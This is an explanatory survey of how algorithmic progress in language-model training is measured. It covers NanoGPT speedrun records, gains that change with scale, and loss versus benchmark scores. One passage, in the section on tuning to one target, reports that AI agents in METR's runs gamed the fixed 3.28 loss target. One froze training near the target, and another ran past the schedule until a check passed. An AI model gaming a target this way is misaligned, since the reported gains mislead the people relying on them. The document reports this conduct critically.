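In a speedrun, contestants try to train a model to a set level of performance in the least time. The organisers fix the target and usually the data and hardware, and contestants may change almost everything else. Records come with a date and public code, so anyone can rerun them and see what changed, without having to guess how much compute a company used but didn't disclose. Contestants usually start from the current record, so a new technique counts only for what it adds to the earlier ones, which avoids the problem with multiplying separately measured gains.

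What a contest can measure depends on what its organisers hold fixed.

| Contest | Fixed | Free |
|---|---|---|
| DAWNBench | Dataset, target accuracy | Model, training method, hardware |
| MLPerf Training (main division) | Dataset, target, model | Hardware, software, some settings |
| CIFAR-10 speedruns | Dataset, target accuracy, one chip | Model, training method |
| AlgoPerf | Datasets, targets, models, hardware | Optimiser and its settings |
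| NanoGPT speedrun | Text, target loss, eight chips | Model design, optimiser, code |

DAWNBench and MLPerf times alone are weak evidence of algorithmic progress, because a faster time may come from newer or additional chips. AlgoPerf isolates the training algorithm but does not allow better architectures. The NanoGPT speedrun and the CIFAR-10 speedruns, which use tiny images in ten categories, fix the hardware and allow improvements to both the training algorithm and the architecture.

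### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the task for the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 nats (a perplexity of about 27) on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters). That reproduction took 45 minutes.

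Contestants can change the architecture, optimiser, batch size and code, but not the stream of training tokens. Loss varies by chance from run to run, so they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28. The ban on changing the tokens also rules out better tokenisers. In January 2025, one contestant used a tokeniser that nearly halved the vocabulary and finished in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99. Jordan lists the run as notable but not as a record.

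| Record | Minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (May 2024) | 45 | Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 |
| 2 (June 2024) | 31.4 | Rotary position encoding, better learning rate |
| 3 (October 2024) | 24.9 | The Muon optimiser |
| 5 (October 2024) | 15.2 | New activation function, normalisation inside attention |
| 9 (November 2024) | 8.2 | Extra connections that skip layers |
| 12 (November 2024) | 5.03 | FlexAttention, a tool for computing attention efficiently |
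| 20 (January 2025) | 2.99 | A mix of long and short attention windows, merged weights |
| October 2025 | 2.33 | Many small changes to attention, batch sizes and code |
| May 2026 | 1.35 | A learned gate on attention, which allowed a shorter run |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | Changes by an AI system |

The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes that cut it to 2 minutes 20 seconds by October, each saving at most about 4 seconds. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes the Yale class project that set the May 2026 record of 81.2 seconds. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

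The clock doesn't run while software compiles the code for the chips, which can take about five minutes, longer than the training itself. After record 21, Jordan banned a compiler setting that saved about 3 seconds of training but added 25 minutes of compilation. Machines also differ slightly in speed, so contestants rerun the current record and measure their improvement against that rerun. In an example from METR (2026), the old record's official time was 86.10 seconds, but it took 86.74 when rerun. The new version took 86.22, which was 0.52 faster, so the maintainer subtracted 0.52 from the official time and recorded 85.58. Errors in these differences could add up over dozens of records, though they are tiny compared with the total gain.

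### A rate that depends on the starting date

The next table calculates the yearly rate up to June 2026 from several starting points.

| Starting point | Total speedup | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1, May 2024 | 35 | 5.7 |
| Record 12, November 2024 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Record 21, January 2025 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| October 2025 | 1.8 | about 2.5 |
| Record 1, but dated to GPT-2's release in early 2019 | 35 | 1.6 |

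The first twelve records cut the time ninefold in under six months, a pace of nearly 100 times a year. This pace overstates how fast the field was making discoveries, because most of these records used existing ideas. METR (2026) looked at where the ideas came from in the first 77 records, which gave a 31-fold speedup by March 2026. Ideas taken unchanged from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0 and new inventions for 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the Muon optimiser, compared with a third of the later ones.

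Most of the early gain therefore came from bringing an old recipe up to date. The date of such a record marks when somebody added a technique to this code, not when researchers discovered it, so it makes sense to spread the early gains over the years since 2019, as the last row of the table does. This reasoning applies less well to the later gains, which contestants mostly worked out in 2025 and 2026. Inventions alone improved speed by about 1.3 times a year over the first 22 months. This is a conservative figure for new ideas, since many adaptations also took original work.

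A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* analysed the records in order, ignoring their dates, and found that training time falls roughly as a power of the record number. A statistical test put a break at record 12, the switch to FlexAttention. The exponent is about −0.80 before the break, so doubling the number of records cuts the time by 43%, and about −0.53 after it, so a doubling cuts the time by 31%. The analysis covered the first 58 records, but the later curve has roughly held since, with an exponent of about −0.58 between records 21 and 82.

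Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* found a similar pattern in world records for 25 categories of video-game speedruns, but had too little data to confirm it for machine-learning benchmarks. If training records follow a power law, the rate of improvement per year depends on how often people submit them.

### Hours of work behind each record

METR tried to estimate the effort directly by interviewing two prolific contestants and having a language model judge, from the code changes and discussions, how long each record had taken. For the six records with both kinds of estimate, the contestants reported 142 hours, 1.58 times the model's figure, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.62). This gives a total of about 1,650 hours up to April 2026, or around $250,000 at $150 an hour.

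Before record 19, each 1% improvement cost around $200 in labour. Since then, each has cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, with no clear upward trend. METR was surprised by this stability and doubts that it would continue over a wider range. If the stability is real, the yearly rate in the later part of the contest mostly reflects how many hours people chose to spend on it, and twice the hours would have produced roughly twice as many 1% improvements. In that case, the contest can show how much improvement a given amount of work produces, but its yearly rate is a poor guide to the rate at a large company, which can assign far more people.

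The list of records also leaves out failures. Both contestants told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. The contestant who set record 58 tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only one worked. djdumpling and two classmates ran dozens of failed experiments before saving 0.6 seconds. Leaving out the failures makes the gains look easier than they were, though it doesn't change how much faster training has become. METR's estimate also leaves out most of the work behind the papers that contestants borrowed from.

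### Does less time mean fewer operations?

Speedruns measure time, whereas most estimates of algorithmic progress count operations. A team can save time without saving operations, for instance by keeping the chips busier or using less precise arithmetic. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (March 2026) tests how much this matters. Its author, Hans Gundlach, who was also lead author on the experiments with LSTMs and transformers, asked two AI tools, Claude and Codex, to estimate the training tokens and operations (FLOP) for each record. The estimated operations fell almost as fast as time, and all other savings together cut the time by a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest.

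By Jordan's figures, Karpathy's baseline needed 10 billion tokens and the three-minute version needed 0.73 billion, a 13.7-fold reduction. Training time fell 15-fold. If each token took about as many operations as before, everything other than the reduction in tokens sped up training by a factor of about 1.1. This rough estimate matches what Gundlach found.

Some records saved time through engineering alone. Spreading Muon's extra work across the chips made training 16% faster, a new version of the software library PyTorch added 9%, and switching some calculations to 16-bit numbers added 5%. Multiplied together, these three changes give a 1.33-fold speedup. In the list of changes from mid-2025, engineering accounts for about 9 of the 28 seconds saved. Unless the AI tools miscounted the operations, Gundlach's 1.1 must therefore be a net figure that includes other changes that made the chips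 less productive. Muon is one such change, since it slowed each step until contestants spread its work across the chips.

The baseline also makes engineering look less important than it was historically, because Karpathy's 2024 code already used the chips well. To estimate the earlier gains, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 Karpathy spent reproducing it in 2024. He divided out a tenfold fall in the price of computation and a threefold fall in the number of operations, which left a factor of about 2.25 for better use of the hardware.

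That remainder is very uncertain because it depends on how many times OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text, which OpenAI never published. Gundlach assumes 10 passes, close to the most credible report of 12. He rejects 20, partly because the remainder would then fall below 1, meaning that engineering had become worse. That check is reasonable, but it uses the remainder to help choose the number of passes, so the result is not independent evidence that the gain was small.

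METR reports that a similar calculation by Whitfill gives a yearly rate for operations close to Gundlach's, at around 1.6 to 1.7, but he estimates a 707-fold gain in training time on fixed hardware since 2019. Over seven years, 1.6 to 1.7 times a year compounds to a factor of 27 to 41. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 must come from faster use of the hardware, compared with about 2.5 from Gundlach's figures. Part of this gap is probably due to definitions, because Whitfill includes the gain from 16-bit arithmetic, while Gundlach's calculation can treat it as a feature of better chips. So reductions in operations closely match reductions in training time within the contest, but the evidence for this is much weaker in the years before it.

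### Gundlach's 1.6 times a year

Gundlach's main estimate is that efficiency, measured in operations, improved 1.61-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed. He spreads the contest's roughly 28-fold saving over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which assumes that Karpathy's baseline fairly represents the 2019 recipe, apart from its data. Over the contest's own two years, the same saving would mean a more than 5-fold improvement a year.

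Gundlach compares the speedrun's average rate with his team's earlier experiments on innovations from 2012 to 2023. For models trained with about 10^18 FLOP, those experiments imply a total gain of 155-fold, or 1.58 times a year. He calls the match suspiciously close, and it is weaker support than it seems because the 155-fold gain includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, neither of which the speedrun measures. For 2019 to 2023, the years both estimates cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77-fold. To explain the gap, he suggests that contestants may have tuned too closely to the benchmark, that some of their tricks may work only in small models, or that the experiments may have missed some innovations.

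Counting gains from better data would raise the estimated rate. Karpathy's small GPT-2 matched the original on HellaSwag after training on fewer than 10 billion tokens, while the original probably took around 100 billion. Including that tenfold saving gives a total of about 300-fold, or 2.2 times a year, much closer to the 2.8 that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach doubts that better text explains most of that saving. OpenAI trained on a small dataset many times over, and he thinks better text of the same quantity would have saved a factor of only 2 to 4. HellaSwag may also favour the educational web pages that Karpathy used.

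Gundlach also asked Claude to assign each record to one category, and changes to the architecture contributed the most. He checked a sample and found the labels fair, but many records combine several changes, so each category's share is approximate. In a second track, for models with about 350 million parameters and a target of 2.92 nats, the overall gains look similar, though the gains in operations and in time differ somewhat more.

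### Tuning to one target

A fixed target makes records comparable, but it also rewards tricks that work only for that target. When METR had AI agents try to beat record 78, one agent stopped updating a large part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target. Another kept training past the end of the schedule and stopped at the first check that met the target. The contest's maintainer would have rejected both changes as brittle, although he considered freezing part of the model late in training a reasonable technique.

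Such details matter more as the runs get shorter. One of the better ideas from METR's agents was a faster way to load data, which saved about 0.4%. That is useful in an 85-second run but doesn't necessarily help a model learn from less compute. Gundlach recommends that future studies of the contest measure operations and tokens instead of seconds.

Jordan agrees that some of the methods probably won't work at larger scale. When he applied the October 2024 recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reaching GPT-2's HellaSwag score cost 2.5 times less than with Karpathy's version. The record's gain at the contest's own model size was larger, at least 3.4 times. Other improvements have been useful outside the contest. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the latest gains in his nanochat project came from the speedrun.

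### AI agents among the contestants

By April 2026, AI agents shared credit with human partners for four records. METR judged that none of the four ideas was deep, but that they were similar to recent human contributions. One agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody disclosed how much the agents' runs cost or how many failed.

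METR's own runs give a better idea of the cost. It let six models work from record 78 for up to five days, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. Most of the money went on experiments. METR then reran the models' solutions, because the fastest of many noisy runs is fast partly by luck. Claude Opus 4.8 had found a real speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. The maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's real speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. By METR's estimate of human costs, people would have achieved more with $10,000.

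Recursive's 3% improvement in June was already larger than anything in those runs. Agents have also done well on another track, which ranks optimisers by how few training steps they need. In May 2026, Prime Intellect, an AI company that has sponsored contestants, had agents run about 10,000 experiments. They reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving. In Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 models, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 has the best result, at 2,726 steps.

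## When the size of a gain depends on the scale of training

The October 2024 speedrun recipe saved less at 1.5 billion parameters than at the contest's model size. Other innovations save more as models grow, so a yearly rate of progress can partly reflect how fast training budgets grew.

### From a number to a function

Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach a given loss, the new method needs C/f(C).

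Suppose that both methods follow power laws and have the same irreducible loss. The loss above that floor is aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one. Equal performance means:

aC^(−α) = b(C/f)^(−β)

Solving for f gives:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is a constant. This is the parallel shift that most estimates assume. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing with compute. It also falls below 1 at a small enough scale, where the old method is the better one. For LSTMs and the early "retro" transformer, the fitted lines cross at roughly 3 × 10^12 FLOP. (If the old method levels off before it reaches the target loss, no amount of compute is enough and f has no finite value.)

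The retraining experiments gave exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for the retro transformer, so α/β is about 0.75 and the gain grows with the fourth root of compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.25, or 1.42, each year even if no new algorithms are invented.

However, C in this formula is the compute that the old method would need. Developers gave up LSTMs years ago, and it was the compute for transformers that grew 4.1-fold a year. In terms of the new method's compute, C′, the gain is:

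C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/α) · C′^(β/α − 1)

The exponent is now one third instead of one quarter, and the gain grows 60% a year, close to the 63% that Gundlach and colleagues report. Both rates describe the same pair of curves, but the choice between them greatly changes the estimated gain far from the data. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fitted lines give a gain of about 230-fold if the LSTM has that much compute and about 1,400-fold if the transformer does.

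### Kaplan's split and Chinchilla's

A gain can also change with scale when the architecture and the data stay the same. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. The Chinchilla paper recommended increasing parameters and data at nearly the same pace:

Kaplan: N ∝ C^0.73, D ∝ C^0.27

Chinchilla: N ∝ C^0.45, D ∝ C^0.55

A developer who follows Kaplan's rule therefore gets further from the best split between parameters and training tokens as compute budgets grow. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the original Chinchilla constants give 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

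To calculate the gain, Gundlach and colleagues put Kaplan's N and D into the Chinchilla scaling law and work out how much compute would reach the same loss with the best split. Their formula gives these values:

| Training compute with Kaplan's split (FLOP) | Gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

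Someone who compared the two rules at 10^19 FLOP would have found almost no difference and might have dropped the idea. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar pattern in a literature review, where the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

At PaLM's budget, the formula behind the table gives a gain of about 26, compared with the 4 that Ho and colleagues first estimated. Most of the difference arises because the formula measures the gain against Kaplan's rule, which Google did not follow exactly. Applied literally, the rule would have given PaLM more than 2 trillion parameters and only 180 billion training tokens, but Google used 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. Measured against that actual split, the same scaling law gives a gain of 3.6.

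The estimated gain also depends on the constants used. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the gain from PaLM's actual split is only about 1.7, close to Ho and colleagues' corrected figure of 1.6.

### Rebuilding eleven years of progress

Gundlach and colleagues combine these pieces to estimate how much efficiency improved between 2012 and 2023. They start from an LSTM and evaluate each gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level their trend for notable models reaches in 2023. The last column uses logarithms because the gains multiply.

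| Step | Gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent steps account for 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted the retro transformer's results by calculation instead of training any transformers with Kaplan's split, so the 3.7 mainly determines how much of the gain is attributed to the transformer and how much to the Chinchilla rule. The total depends almost entirely on the two fitted lines for the LSTM and the retro transformer.

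The same innovations bring much smaller gains at a smaller scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives a gain of 155 times if compute is held at 10^18 FLOP and 21,400 times if compute grows as it did up to 2025. Forethought converts these gains into doubling times of about 13 and 7 months by counting from 2017. But the LSTM baseline represents 2012, and counting from then gives about 21 and 11 months. Both gains come from the first version of the experiments. The revised fits still give about 160 times at 10^18 FLOP, but the gain along the compute trend is now the 3,360 times for 2023.

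The total of 3,360 is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 from the observational study by Ho and colleagues. The disagreement is larger than this suggests, because the 22,000 compounds their average rate over only about nine years. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, halving every 8 months would give about 93,000, which is 28 times the reconstructed total. The gain per year is 2.1 times in the reconstruction and 2.8 times in the observational study.

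Better data, which the reconstruction leaves out, could explain part of that gap. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from newer datasets, which would be more than enough to matter, but they measured it in small models, and part of it comes from later years.

Mixture of experts could account for more of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues treat its gain as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two scaling studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP, and the other 20 times at 10^20. Using 7 instead of 2 raises the total to about 12,000, and using 20 raises it to about 34,000. The reconstruction can therefore reach the observational figure, but the inputs can vary so much that a match would be weak evidence for either number.

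### Extrapolating beyond the experiments

In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho objects that the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, or below 10^17 for the LSTMs, while the first version of the paper drew conclusions about training at 10^23 FLOP. He calls this "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude.

The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. To match a retro transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fitted LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, around eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM training run. The calculation assumes that the LSTM's line stays straight over that range, and nobody has tested this by training an LSTM with anywhere near that much compute.

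The 95% intervals on the fitted exponents are at most ±0.001, but they only cover scatter around the lines, not the chance that better tuning would have changed the LSTM's slope. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% narrower or wider. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they kept the coefficients fixed instead. The first test is fairer, because the second also changes what the fits predict for runs they actually carried out. Even the first test's range covers yearly rates from about 1.8 to 2.6. Their choice of irreducible loss matters much less.

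Seemingly negligible differences in slope also add up over such distances. The exponent is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the retro one, but Gundlach and colleagues treat the slopes as equal and use a constant gain of about 1.3. Taken at face value, the fitted lines would put that gain at about 2 by 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and the total at around 7,200. The first version of their paper had a total of 6,930 for the same years, and revising the analysis cut that in half.

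Other studies give mixed evidence on whether architectures differ in slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite one that found the same exponent for LSTMs and another kind of recurrent network, and a second that found little difference among several translation models, including a hybrid of LSTM and transformer. A third, on speech, found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. The transformer's advantage seems likely to grow with scale, but any estimate of how fast it grows at large scale is close to a guess.

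Other gains shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper claiming that data filtering helps small training runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that holds generally, the 12-fold gain from newer datasets may be much smaller in large models and could not explain the gap with the observational estimate. Ho and colleagues also expect some tokenisers and settings to lose their value with scale.

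Scale dependence also does not easily explain recent progress. If most of the measured gain came from using a few old innovations with more and more compute, progress should slow when compute stops growing. But capabilities kept improving in 2025, when training compute hardly grew. Ho's survey for Epoch AI gives better data as the more likely explanation.

### The choice of baseline

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old method serves as the reference. Suppose a company trains a transformer with mixture of experts every year and changes only the compute, which grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. The table starts the gain over LSTMs at an invented value of 100 and increases it by 63% a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues calculate. It keeps the gain over an ordinary dense transformer at 2, which is also their figure.

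| Year | Relative compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 266 | 2 |
| 4 | 69 | 433 | 2 |

Algorithmic progress looks exponential when measured against the LSTM, but measuring against the dense transformer shows none, which is accurate because the company has invented nothing since the first year. Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed score would also show no progress, because the recipe needs as much compute for that score in year 4 as in year 1.

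The column for the LSTM is still correct. It shows how much compute the company saves by not using LSTMs, and that saving does grow. But 63% a year is not the rate at which new methods are arriving. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a trend could continue indefinitely without any improvement on current models.

A similar confusion can occur in a statistical fit. If the sample moves from LSTMs to transformers, a formula with one fixed slope for compute cannot represent a gap between them that widens as compute increases. Some of that widening may then appear in the estimated effect of time.

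### Measuring against the previous recipe

In Davidson's invented example of mixture of experts, training runs grow from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP after the discovery. An analyst who credits the discovery with the 4-fold gain it gives at the larger scale also counts the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute. Davidson argued in November 2026 that AI companies probably avoid most of this problem because they keep updating the baseline.

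When a company compares each new recipe with the one before, compute has much less time to grow between them. In Davidson's other invented example, compute triples in a year, and the gain is about 3.3 at the new scale and 2.5 at the old one. Growth in compute therefore inflates the year's gain by a factor of about 1.33.

More frequent measurement would reduce the overstatement further. Suppose that compute and methods both change steadily through that year and that the company measures every four months. Compute then grows only 1.44-fold between measurements, and the slope changes only a third as much from one recipe to the next. Chained together, the three measurements overstate the gain by a factor of about 1.1 instead of 1.33. The company would still test the year's last recipe at a larger scale than its first, so the chained figure would differ slightly from the gain in a year with no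 growth in compute.

This approach also needs far less extrapolation. In Davidson's example, the company has to extend the old recipe's scaling curve by one order of magnitude, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, compared with eight for the LSTM. But errors compound when comparisons are chained together. If the newest recipe is always better tuned and each comparison comes out 5% too high as a result, three comparisons a year overstate the yearly factor by 16%.

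Davidson is guessing about what companies do, and he assumes that rumoured efficiency gains of 10 times a year come from the same kind of comparison. He wants companies to publish the data for both the old and the new amount of compute, which would let outsiders work out how quickly a gain changes with scale in the largest training runs. In his example, the gain rises from 2.5 to 3.3 as compute triples, so it grows roughly with the fourth root of compute.

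## Loss or task scores as the measure of performance

A compute-equivalent gain compares two recipes at equal performance, so its size depends on how the analyst measures performance. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and o3, from April 2025, predict unseen code almost equally well, but o3 is much better at solving problems. An analyst comparing the two would find hardly any progress over those eleven months using loss, but a great deal using test scores.

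Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, the LSTM experiments and the NanoGPT speedrun all use loss, while Scher's thresholds use test scores. This difference could explain part of the gap between the estimate of 3× a year and those of 16× or 60×.

### What loss registers

Loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, depends on the probability a model gives to each token and not just on its top guess, so it can reflect small improvements that would leave every answer on a multiple-choice test unchanged. It is also less noisy, because it is averaged over many more items. Even a modest collection of text contains hundreds of thousands of tokens, while a model that gets half the questions right on a 200-question test has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Loss has no top score for models to reach, although it falls more slowly as they approach its irreducible part. Scaling laws are mostly formulas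 for loss, so a change in loss can be converted fairly directly into compute. Kaplan says loss also helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

However, a loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing which text it was measured on. Chinchilla has a perplexity of 7.16 on Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4o has a perplexity of about 2.5 on OpenAI's code. Much of that difference comes from the text, since code repeats names and follows strict rules, which makes it easier to predict.

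The tokeniser also affects loss, which is the total error over a text divided by the number of tokens. Suppose a new tokeniser splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code as well as before makes the same total error, but its loss per token rises from, say, 0.904 to 0.904/0.9 = 1.004. On OpenAI's test, this increase would more than cancel the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would avoid the problem.

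A third difficulty is the training data. Patel and Han deliberately varied the training text, so they scored their models on questions and accepted noisier results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions that laboratories adjust the share of code in the training mix. A company that raised this share would probably lower its models' loss on code even if they got no better at anything else.

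Loss also leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining. This omission was minor for GPT-3, but it is significant for models that get much of their skill from reinforcement learning.

### What task scores register

Test scores reflect post-training and measure something closer to what users want than loss does. Their main weakness is that a test doesn't stay useful for long. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

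MMLU scores rose by less than four points in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 because the test had run out of questions that could distinguish the models, not because progress had nearly stopped. A harder test can't distinguish the older models, because they all score close to zero on it.

Developers can also tune models for popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. Leaks are less likely to affect loss measured on a company's private code, though the company may have trained its models on similar code of its own.

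### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around saturation by estimating the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each model, rather as a chess site rates both players and puzzles. Its formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The S-shaped function σ turns the difference between them into a score from 0 to 100%, which is 50% when the two are equal. The slope, α_b, is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can answer one of them can answer most of the rest.

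The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Every model had to have scores on at least four benchmarks, so that the overlaps would place all the models and benchmarks on a common scale. A least-squares fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, and neither would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. The fit therefore sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

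On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula predicts that they would get 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, so the two models look similar on that test. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, it predicts 6% and 61%. Each test separates only models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but models tested on both make it possible to put the two ranges on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with rescaled numbers and up-to-date data.

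The fit uses neither dates nor training compute, so any trend in the results comes from the scores, not from an assumption about progress. The record has risen by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

That convenience depends on reducing a model to one number. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explains 71% of the variance on average. Some of its errors are systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. If the mix of tests shifts towards programming, laboratories that specialise in it will appear to improve faster. The newest and hardest tests are also poorly calibrated because few models do well on them yet, and according to the paper, their estimated difficulty is probably too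 high.

The shape of σ also determines which differences in capability count as equal, so a rise from 1.0 to 1.5 may not represent as much improvement as a rise from 2.0 to 2.5. One check is to compare capability with METR's measure of how long a task models can complete. Capability explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that length, and a rise of 0.55 units corresponds to tasks 7.6 times as long. This is somewhat reassuring, but both measures reward skills that reinforcement learning is good at teaching, so they could share a distortion.

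### From capability to six times a year

The study converts capability gains into compute savings by dividing Δb, the yearly rise in capability from better methods, by k, the capability gained per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k) each year. With k taken from families of models that share a recipe, the main estimate of this factor is about 6, and the 95% intervals for different families span 2 to 50.

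The pace of the record provides a rough check on that figure. If the compute of leading models grows fivefold a year and k is 0.18, the value from the first LLaMA models, compute adds 0.18 × ln 5 = 0.29 units a year. Better methods must then account for the other 0.26, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 4.2 each year. The ends of the interval for the record's pace give factors of 2.4 and 8.3. A k of 0.25 would lower the central figure to 1.8, so the result depends at least as much on k as on the record's pace.

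Comparisons at a fixed capability don't need k, because they directly track the compute needed to reach it. On this scale, they give a median reduction of about 10 times a year, but estimates for single thresholds range from 2 to 400 times, for the same reasons that affected Scher's lines. Comparisons at fixed compute use the same curves to measure the gain in capability. With the LLaMA slope, a model should gain about 0.30 units for each year of better methods, which is nearly twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This gain is less sensitive to errors in compute, since a 1.5-fold error shifts it by only 0.07 units, but the uncertainty returns when the analyst divides by k to express the gain as a saving in compute.

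Epoch AI made a check of this kind by comparing the MMLU scores of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute. The models came out a little over five years apart, so Epoch's rate of 2 to 5 times a year compounds to a gain of about 40 to 4,000 times.

This range is wide partly because of MMLU. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 and scored 42.5 points higher on the test. A 2025 model that matched GPT-4 with GPT-3's compute would therefore show a 70-fold gain, or about 2.2 times a year. But GPT-4 also benefited from nearly three years of better methods, and matching its score with 2020 methods would have taken more than 70 times GPT-3's compute. The conversion from scores to compute is also very unstable near the top of the test, where one or two percentage points can represent a large difference in compute.

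### OpenAI's loss curve

Until late 2026, outsiders could estimate progress in the pretraining of leading models only from test scores or from old, small models. That November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 base models (models before any post-training) on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki wants laboratories to adopt log-perplexity as a common measure for safety standards. In his view, most AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, or equivalently a good compressor. For example, a loss of 0.904 nats means the model could in principle compress the code to about 1.3 bits per token.

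Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines for METR, one falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and the other by 0.156 a year afterwards. They left out the last point on OpenAI's chart, an internal model. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the line.

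The loss also fell unevenly before 2026, although the line fitted to that period is straight. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.904 for GPT-4o. That drop of 0.086 is larger than the fitted line's entire fall before the break, which is about 0.07. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5 was the exception, which he attributes to its size. The loss therefore fell quickly at first, then hardly at all for the main models, and then quickly again.

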